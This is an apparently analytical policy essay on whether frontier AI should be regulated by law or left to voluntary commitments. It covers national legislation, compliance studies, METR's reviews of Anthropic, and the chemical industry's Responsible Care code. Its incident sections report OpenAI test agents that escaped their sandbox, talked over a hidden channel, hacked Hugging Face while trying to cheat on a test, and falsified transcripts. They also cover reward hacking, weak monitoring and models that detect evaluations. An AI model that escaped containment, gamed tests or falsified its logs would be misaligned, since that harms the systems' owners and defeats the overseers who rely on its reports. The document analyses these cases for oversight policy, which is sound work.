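Canada tried to legislate before ChatGPT was released. In June 2022 ministers introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue. In September 2023 the government launched a voluntary code for advanced generative AI to cover the period until the law could take effect. Companies that signed promised to assess risks, test their systems and tell people when they were dealing with AI. That autumn ministers proposed amendments to add general-purpose systems to the bill, much as the EU had done with its own.

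The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended. It was already in trouble because critics objected that the government had consulted too few people and left important definitions to later regulations. The next government appointed a minister for AI, Evan Solomon, who put more emphasis on economic benefits and did not want to bring the bill back unchanged. In December 2026, Canada still had no binding frontier rules, and the temporary code meant to prepare for the law was still in place.

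Australia's reasoning was close to the EU's. In January 2024 its government concluded that existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent harm from AI, and that voluntary measures were insufficient for high-risk uses. That September it proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. They would have covered the most advanced general-purpose models regardless of use, because nobody could foresee all their uses. While consulting on the proposal, the government published a nearly identical voluntary standard.

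In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until officials had finished looking for gaps in existing law. Looking for gaps first made sense for most uses of AI, since consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws already apply to them. It was less relevant to how a foreign company trains and tests a frontier model, which those laws barely cover. The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the guardrails anyway. Australia relied on existing law instead and set up an AI Safety Institute with about A$30 million. In December 2026 it still had no binding rules for frontier models.

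### Better evidence or a lower standard of proof

| | What would justify law | Evidence at the time | Decision | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Foreseeable large-scale harm; conflicting national laws | Rapid gains in capability, but no large-scale harm | Binding duties agreed in 2023 | Enforcement under way |
| South Korea | Legal certainty, competitiveness, protection of rights | Fake sexual images; little about frontier risk | Light binding law passed in 2024 | In force, with a grace period on fines |
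| Canada | Risks from high-impact systems | Much the same as the EU's | Voluntary code; bill lapsed in 2025 | No binding frontier rules |
| Australia | Gaps in existing law | Stronger evidence of capability than in 2023 | Guardrails proposed in 2024, dropped in 2025 | No binding frontier rules |
| Japan | Failure of existing law and guidance | Much the same as Australia's | Promotion law without penalties, 2025 | Guidance |

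The countries that legislated did not have better evidence of danger than those that held back. If anything, the EU had worse evidence, because its negotiators settled the main rules in 2023, two years before Australia abandoned its plans, and models became much more capable in between. If that kind of evidence had been decisive, the governments that waited would have been more likely to legislate.

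The EU legislated largely because it accepted a lower standard of proof. It was willing to act on foreseeable harm and to use a measure of computing power in place of proof that a particular model was dangerous. It had also seen the limits of voluntary codes on hate speech and disinformation. South Korea needed less evidence because its law requires so little of frontier developers. In the earlier threshold rule, both the cost (*C*) and the share of the loss prevented (*r*) are close to zero for that law.

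Australia and Canada are harder to explain by a standard of proof, since each decided that law was justified and then changed course without finding that AI was less dangerous than it had thought. They may instead have come to see greater drawbacks in legislating. Australia has fewer than 30 million people and the EU has about 450 million, so Australia has more reason to fear that companies won't bother with its rules. Two governments could therefore apply the same standard of proof to the same danger and reach different decisions.

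Legislative timing also mattered. The EU already had a bill in progress when ChatGPT appeared, so it could add general-purpose models without starting again. Canada also had a bill, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. Five cases are too few to show how much of the difference comes from timing and how much from attitudes to risk. But a government with a suitable bill ready can act on evidence that a government without one would find too weak to justify years of drafting and negotiation.

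The governments that held back can now learn from the EU's enforcement without having to enforce a law themselves. Canada, Australia and Japan could each ask OpenAI and Anthropic for the same account of containment breaches that the Commission demanded, then compare the answers. If the companies tell them all the same things, legal compulsion adds little to a voluntary request. If the Commission learned about breaches that the companies kept from the others, that would be direct evidence that the law made a difference.

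## Checking whether companies keep their commitments

A government that can't demand documents has to judge companies' compliance mostly from what the companies publish. Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments is probably the most detailed attempt to do this. It covers conduct only up to the end of 2024, so it doesn't describe current compliance, but its method is a good example of what can be proved with a compliance score.

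### How 16 companies scored on the White House commitments

The White House never said what would count as keeping a commitment, so Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 requirements, using the original wording. For example, a promise about research on social risks became four requirements, one of which was to "protect children". A company earned a point for a requirement if its own public documents contained enough evidence that the company had met it. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and requirement. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

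OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The average was 53%.

Scores also varied widely between commitments. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% for model weights, but only 17% matches its scores for individual companies.) The 92% is inflated because eight of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, and most of those got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%.

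Some of the individual requirements are more revealing than the averages:

| Requirement | Companies with public evidence of meeting it (of 16) |
| --- | --- |
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

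Every company described what its models could do, which companies also do to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI).

The researchers disagreed on a quarter of the scores, partly because the promises were vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. If a legislature copied such vague wording into a statute, breaches would be just as hard to prove.

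### More recent measures

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, including answers to a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. The table gives the overall and safety framework grades from the institute's summary.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
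| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

These grades reflect the experts' own view of good practice, so a company can keep all its promises and still fail. The panel also included people who campaign for stricter AI rules, such as the founder of Encode. The index is therefore better evidence of the gap between voluntary practice and what some experts want than of whether companies keep their promises.

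The nearest thing to an audit of the Seoul commitments is METR's index of safety frameworks, which lists six of the 20 signatories as having none. Publishing a framework was the central promise and the easiest to check, so a 30% failure rate is poor. But counting frameworks doesn't show whether the other 14 companies follow theirs.

Someone has to look inside the companies to find out whether they keep their commitments. METR tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents working inside these companies might escape their developers' control. All four took part voluntarily, so the pilot provided no evidence about companies that would have refused.

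### When companies rewrite their promises

A compliance score is hard to interpret if the promise changes. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It could no longer break that commitment, so anyone scoring it against the new text would have found better compliance. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

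Anthropic's main reason, that a company pausing alone would let less careful rivals set the pace, applies to any voluntary pause. Amodei also said the company needed the flexibility when he replied in October to criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, including strong safeguards against biological misuse and the delayed release of Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly but thinks other considerations forced the company to act in several cases.

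Companies can reasonably want flexibility in their commitments. They wrote their first frameworks before anyone knew how to measure the dangers, and a company that could never amend a bad test would have to keep using it. But companies benefit most from flexibility when a promise becomes hard to keep, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or avoiding a burden. The timing of a change gives some indication, so a company that loosens a threshold just before one of its models reaches it deserves more suspicion than one that does so years ahead.

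Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows that the company had updated two thresholds since its previous risk report, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Changes like these may well be improvements, but they make it harder to compare a company's compliance from one year to the next.

A company's conduct and promises can also move in opposite directions. In February, Anthropic stopped promising to pause, but in April it held back Mythos. A study of its documents alone would have recorded the dropped promise but missed the delay. The delay shows that a company will sometimes give up revenue even when no law requires it.

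### What METR could confirm at Anthropic

In its 186-page August report, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of one danger, misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The danger is that a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions.

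Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because AI capabilities are improving quickly, this is much less reassuring than simple agreement would be.

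Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but couldn't independently check the facts. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it removed nothing.

Anthropic withheld parts of its report from the public. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) explains that Anthropic publicly admitted that its monitoring missed some of its agents' work and could easily be disabled. The company described the specific weaknesses only in the private version, to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. This was sensible because a model that learned about the weaknesses might exploit them. But examples withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

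METR had much better access for a second project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said that 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised it.

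The public can't check this conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up. METR could reveal where the redactions mattered but not what they hid.

The speed mattered because Anthropic treated a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had "not yet" doubled the pace, but admitted some doubt. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic considered it plausible that the factor had exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July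 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If a promise takes effect at a threshold and the company decides whether that threshold has been reached, a compliance study based on public documents can miss the most important question, which is whether the company's decision was correct.

METR (2026) also agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's earlier report, from February, that the risk from automated research was very low, but it criticised the report's evidence. That evidence included a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented. Its agreement is therefore good evidence that the danger was low at the time, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is good at assessing itself.

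Some critics doubt that METR can be an effective check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that its people are socially close to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR discloses the social ties, and its published criticisms are some evidence that they haven't silenced it. The point about access is harder to answer. Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators doesn't solve this, because it is another voluntary commitment. A law could make evaluators' access permanent, but it wouldn't give METR more staff.

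### Separating disclosure from conduct

Let *k* be the share of promises that companies keep, and *d* the share of those kept promises for which they publish proof. If companies never publish false claims, their average score is

score = *k* × *d*

The 17% score for protecting model weights could mean that companies kept 17% of these promises and published proof every time, or that they kept 85% and published proof for a fifth of the ones they kept. A government would want to respond very differently in these two cases.

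Secrecy is a plausible explanation, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help thieves, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had published evidence for each security requirement, so other companies could probably have revealed more without much danger.

Companies may also publish policies they don't follow, which raises the score. The score is then not even a reliable minimum for *k*.

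Studies that use companies' admissions have the opposite problem. They can penalize honesty, because a company that keeps quiet about a failure looks safer than one that discloses the same failure. For example, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several embarrassing facts that Anthropic disclosed in August, including that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions.

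This also affects how to judge a disclosure law once it is in force. Suppose companies keep 85% of their promises, and a law raises the share of those with published proof from 20% to 60%. The score rises from 17% to 51%, although no company has become safer. The fuller frameworks that companies published as US and EU deadlines approached may partly reflect more disclosure rather than safer practices.

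To find out whether companies keep their promises, a government could choose a few promises at random, have an auditor check them at every company that made them, and publish the pass rates without the sensitive details. The outside auditors that six companies promised in September's White House accord could do this now, if the companies let them publish the results.

### Promises that companies would have kept anyway

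Even perfect compliance doesn't show that a commitment changed what a company did. For example, all 16 companies would presumably have described their models' abilities without being asked, because they wanted to sell the models.

The seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments already suited the first group's businesses better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The forum's guidance may have helped its members, but they are also the largest developers, with the most staff to write safety documents.

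A better test would compare changes over time. Suppose companies that signed a pledge improve from 50% to 70%, while similar companies that didn't sign improve from 40% to 55%. If both groups would have improved equally without the pledge, it accounts for only 5 points of the signatories' 20-point improvement. Wang and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because they scored companies once and included only signatories. They recommend that companies report what they did differently because of their commitments.

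The 2026 safety index allows a very rough comparison for the Seoul commitments, which Mistral, xAI and Z.ai signed and DeepSeek did not. On safety frameworks, xAI got a D, Z.ai a D-, and Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F. Signing a promise to publish a framework seems to have made little difference to the framework's quality. This is a sample of four companies from three continents, not a controlled experiment, but a strong effect should have been easier to see.

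Binding law needs the same scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic published frameworks before California's SB 53 existed, so their full compliance would be little evidence that the law changed their behavior. Mistral ranked last overall ten months after the EU's duties began, which is weak evidence that a duty without penalties achieves little. China is a small counterexample, since the Future of Life Institute attributes the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own efforts. This suggests that the law improved their practices, though neither company earned more than a D-.

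### When every result is a reason to legislate

Anyone who would draw the same conclusion about legislation whether or not companies keep their promises isn't using the compliance evidence. Supporters of legislation can argue that good compliance means writing the promises into law would add little burden, and that bad compliance shows promises don't work. Opponents can argue that good compliance makes a law look unnecessary, and that bad compliance suggests the promises were impractical.

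When companies already comply, a law costs less to add (*C*), as its supporters say, but it also prevents a smaller share of the loss (*r*), and the threshold rule depends on both. In the earlier example, with a possible loss of $500 billion, the threshold was a 2% yearly chance of harm. If every important developer already did what the law would require, the extra cost might fall from $2 billion a year to $0.5 billion, but *r* might fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and the threshold would rise to 5%.

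The case for binding law is much stronger when compliance is uneven. If the leading companies keep their promises but a few capable rivals don't, the leaders have shown that the measures are practical and already pay for them, so the extra cost of a law might be $0.8 billion. Most of the preventable danger remains, so *r* might be 0.15, and the threshold falls to about 1.1%. The case is this strong only if the law can reach those rivals and their models are dangerous. Many of the low scorers on the White House commitments, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were not frontier developers, so their scores add little to the case for a frontier AI law.

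| Pattern | What it favours |
| --- | --- |
| Auditors confirm that all important developers keep their promises, even when this delays a profitable release | Leaving the arrangement voluntary |
| Leading developers keep their promises and capable rivals within reach of the law don't | A law based on what the leaders already do |
| Companies keep cheap promises and rewrite expensive ones | A law covering the expensive ones, if drafters can define them |
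| Companies try to keep a promise and fail because nobody knows how | Research and a better promise before any mandatory standard |
| Companies publish good documents but nobody inspects their conduct | A right of inspection, before deciding on safety standards |

The evidence from 2026 best fits the patterns in which companies rewrite their promises and outsiders don't inspect their conduct. Four leading developers weakened the pledge that would have burdened them most, and outsiders had checked little of what any company did in private. Anthropic did show restraint to its own disadvantage when it delayed Mythos, but one case at one company is too little to establish the pattern that would favour keeping commitments voluntary.

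The case for a right of inspection is therefore stronger than the case for turning the old pause pledges into law. METR's experience suggests that this right should let the evaluator see the private evidence without the company's permission, and that the company shouldn't make the final decision about what the public learns. Some redactions would still be necessary, but a regulator could decide which ones protect security and which mainly protect the company.

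## Judging what incidents and capability tests show

Few outsiders can inspect AI companies, so most public evidence of danger comes from incidents and from tests of what models can do. Supporters of legislation had plenty of both to cite in 2026. But a frightening event can prove that a danger is real without proving that voluntary commitments can't control it, or that a law would do better. Four questions help to keep these claims apart:

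1. Is the account reliable?
2. Was a voluntary commitment in force that covered what went wrong?
3. Would a binding rule have prevented the incident, or exposed it sooner?
4. Is it likely to happen again?

Reliable evidence of a problem that is likely to recur raises *p*, the estimated chance of harm in the earlier threshold rule. The answers to the questions about commitments and binding rules affect *r*, the share of the loss that a law would prevent.

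### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which act by themselves over many steps, inside isolated virtual computers with no permitted access to the internet, and left off many of the safeguards on its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, without any human telling them to, the agents got out, exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

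Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials, inside OpenAI.

This happened partly because OpenAI had given the agents tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating.

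OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed the forbidden messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty let the test continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected system, and testing resumed. The main break-in began on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. Fortune (2026) reported that the next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, and it publicly disclosed the connection the following day.

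### How far to trust the account

Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. That makes a publicity stunt hard to believe, though Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that some people suspected one.

Three outside researchers also checked what the agents had done, working unpaid for six days at OpenAI's offices with access to more than 1,000 transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. Investigators of future incidents may therefore be unable to rely on an AI system's logs without verifying them.

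There is much less outside evidence on how OpenAI's managers behaved. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the researchers' findings, and the researchers' scope excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. They covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May.

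The best evidence about managers comes from journalists. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The Times saw the messages, but the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from unnamed employees. Yang (2026), in a summary for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports the company's response that it takes every safety report seriously.

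### A gap in the promises and the laws

OpenAI's conduct did not clearly break any of the eight White House commitments of 2023. The commitments included red-teaming, which OpenAI was doing when the agents escaped, but companies did not promise to keep a model contained during testing. In the September 2026 accord, the companies partly filled this gap by agreeing to monitor whether their models hack into other systems.

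It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its own safety framework, which SB 53 made enforceable in January. By February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, was accusing OpenAI of breaking the framework when it released a coding model that the company itself rated a "high" cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). In August the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date" whether any company was complying with SB 53. Until someone with legal powers checks compliance, the Hugging Face incident is better evidence that a commitment was missing than that OpenAI broke one.

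The disclosure laws had a similar gap. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as physical injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard to establish before an investigation. A California official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

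| Rule | Would it have prevented the break-in? | Would it have exposed the problem sooner? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, as written | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Probably not, because of its research exemption | Probably not, for the same reason |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Possibly, through outside audits | Its author thinks it would have applied |
| A duty to report escapes from tests, even if harmless | Possibly, if a regulator had reacted | Yes, if staff had recognised the escape |
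| A duty to monitor agents during internal tests | Probably | Yes |

A broader reporting duty could have helped. Under California's usual 15-day deadline, a report on the late-May escape would have been due by mid-June, almost a month before the break-in. But the people who led OpenAI's response in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although colleagues had seen agents using it. Companies can't report incidents they haven't recognised, so the law would also have to require them to look for incidents.

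Compulsory monitoring therefore seems more useful. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That assessment favours the software because OpenAI already knew what to look for, but even a less effective monitor would probably have been better than none.

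OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request is some evidence that a stricter rule is workable. It also suits OpenAI, which is paying for new controls anyway and would benefit if its rivals had to pay for them too.

### Whether it will happen again

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents misbehaving at major developers. That total includes lesser offences such as faked results, and it's hard to calculate a rate without knowing how many agents the companies ran. Still, several companies had the same kind of failure within months, so carelessness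 at one company can't be the whole explanation.

OpenAI has made an exact repeat of the incident less likely. It now monitors all training and testing in which its more capable models can use tools, and it expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and controls. The incident is therefore weak evidence for regulating products on sale, but much stronger evidence about what happens inside laboratories.

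OpenAI expects many other models, including openly available ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Not all of their developers will have security staff like OpenAI's. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, also predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and serious as AI improves.

### Whether voluntary measures failed

A sceptic about legislation can make a good case from the same facts. The damage was limited and nobody was hurt. OpenAI paused some training, delayed its next model, published a long technical account and gave outsiders access, though no law required it. Courts and prosecutors could also act under existing law. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective much further than researchers intended, and a sceptic could treat that as a technical fault that engineers are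 now fixing.

But these repairs came after the break-in at another company. OpenAI had the monitoring software and chose not to run it on these tests, so prevention did not require a scientific advance. If the Times describes the emails accurately, executives heard a specific warning and put the release date first. Penalties can change that competitive pressure, which promises do little to relieve.

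The emails therefore matter more to the case for binding law than the hack does. The hack shows that a risk exists, and a government could respond by asking for better promises. Evidence that executives knew about the risk and accepted it to save time would suggest that better promises might fail too. Two emails are not enough to establish that they did, since executives at a large company receive many warnings and most of what they are warned about never happens. California's attorney general has opened an investigation and Alabama's has sent a subpoena, so prosecutors may find out what managers knew and when. If managers never understood the warnings, the remedy is mainly better procedures, and the case for fines is weaker.

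### Claude Mythos Preview

The same questions apply to capability tests, though these tests concern a harm that has not happened. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software.

Many people doubted that Mythos Preview was as good at hacking as Anthropic said. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes one who thought it "smells overhyped", because outsiders could not try the model and did not know how much humans had helped it. Others noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that releasing GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin gave a 50% chance that people had exaggerated the model's hacking ability.

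Independent testing has settled some of this. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, in a field that was already advancing quickly. Quinn reported for the news site Digit that AISI could not tell whether the model could do much against well-defended systems.

Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) then reviewed the public evidence for the research group Epoch AI. They found a large and real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5. They couldn't tell whether the model was also much better at finding flaws. Project Glasswing's participants reported finding many more, but they had also spent much more on the search, which would have turned up more flaws even with an older model.

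A seven-month jump should not change many legislators' minds. Anyone who already accepted the trend expected this ability by about the end of 2026, and few legislatures can pass a law in seven months. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, doubts that the model broke the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models, but thinks hacking ability has now passed the point where it is "quite scary". The level of ability matters more than the size of the jump because it determines what damage a model could do.

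Mythos Preview is also poor evidence that voluntary measures fail, since Anthropic chose to hold it back. A rival releasing an equally dangerous model without similar care would be stronger evidence. GPT-5.5 is not clearly such a case, since it was weaker at exploiting flaws and no disaster followed.

### The biology trial

The best evidence for sceptics comes from biology. AI models had outscored experts on written tests about laboratory work, which raised fears that they could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge helps in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models from mid-2025 or a group that had only the internet. The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only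 group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This is close to the kind of finding that should weaken the case for law, and people who cited the written tests as a reason to legislate should lower their estimates of the risk. It also shows that a benchmark can be a poor predictor of what people will achieve with a model.

The trial can't establish how much lower, because only about nine participants completed the core tasks, and it could easily have missed a useful amount of help from AI. For a typical single task, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a great help). The models are also more than a year old, and the trial can't show what AI would do for someone with training. It should therefore reassure legislators more about novices using 2025 models than about anyone using the models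 of December 2026.

The trial doesn't show whether voluntary measures work. If AI gives novices little help, neither voluntary commitments nor a law would have much to prevent.

### AI that does AI research

Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is harder to interpret, because companies measure different things. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

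By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Then, in late November, The News International covered an interview in which Google DeepMind's chief said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

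OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's findings can both be true. Suppose tasks of two to four hours take up a third of a researcher's time, and AI does 46% of that work without using any human time. That saves about 15% of the researcher's total time, so the same work gets done about 1.18 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if researchers had to check the results or wait for computers to become free. A company could therefore double its agents' success rate and see little change in its overall pace. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks is more worrying, but the public can't see most of the evidence for it.

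Sceptics can reasonably say that this evidence is too uncertain to justify a legal limit on AI research. Companies choose what to measure and when to publish it, and they have reasons both to overstate progress, which attracts investors, and to understate it, which helps them avoid regulation. That weakens the case for a limit but strengthens the case for requiring developers to report the same measures every few months. Legislators could then at least tell whether two companies disagree about the facts or have only measured different things.

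### When models suspect a test

Tests are less informative if a model suspects it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it otherwise would. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

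Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. If every test is informative, its rate of bad behaviour is unlikely to be above about 0.3%, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one case. But if the model classifies 960 of them as likely tests and always behaves carefully in those, only the other 40 are informative, and its rate of bad behaviour in situations it doesn't classify as likely tests could be as high as 7%. The earlier threshold for legislating was a 2% yearly chance of harm. That is a different measure from the rate of bad behaviour, but uncertainty this large about the rate could easily move an estimate of harm across such a threshold.

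This is close to the worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and may behave the same way regardless. Sceptics can also argue that suspicion might make some models behave worse, if they decide that nothing they do is real. The Hugging Face agents give some support to both sides. They knew they were taking a test, but some wrote that they were attacking a real company and carried on.

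A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens evidence of what it can do less than evidence of how it will behave. If a model breaks into a system during a test, it is able to break into that system, whether or not it suspected a test. A failure is less conclusive, because the model may not have tried hard or the testers may not have known how to get the best from it. Alarming results about capability therefore deserve more trust than reassuring results about behaviour, and legislators should not treat a clean safety test as cancelling out a dangerous ability.

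## What turned voluntary programmes into law: chemicals

Nobody has yet measured whether voluntary AI commitments reduce harm. Researchers could measure the effect of voluntary programmes in the American chemical industry because a 1986 law requires factories to report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals every year. The duty applies whether or not a factory's owner has joined a voluntary programme, so researchers could compare companies that joined with companies that didn't.

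### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental code that every member had to adopt. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions by 2000.

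The American code contained more than 100 management practices but no required results. For example, members had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes", but each chose how large the reduction would be. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and in the code's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

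King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this was enough. They followed 3,606 factories from 1987 to 1996, about a third of which belonged to members. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each factory's total with what they would expect from a factory of its size in the same part of the industry. Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began and then improved more slowly.

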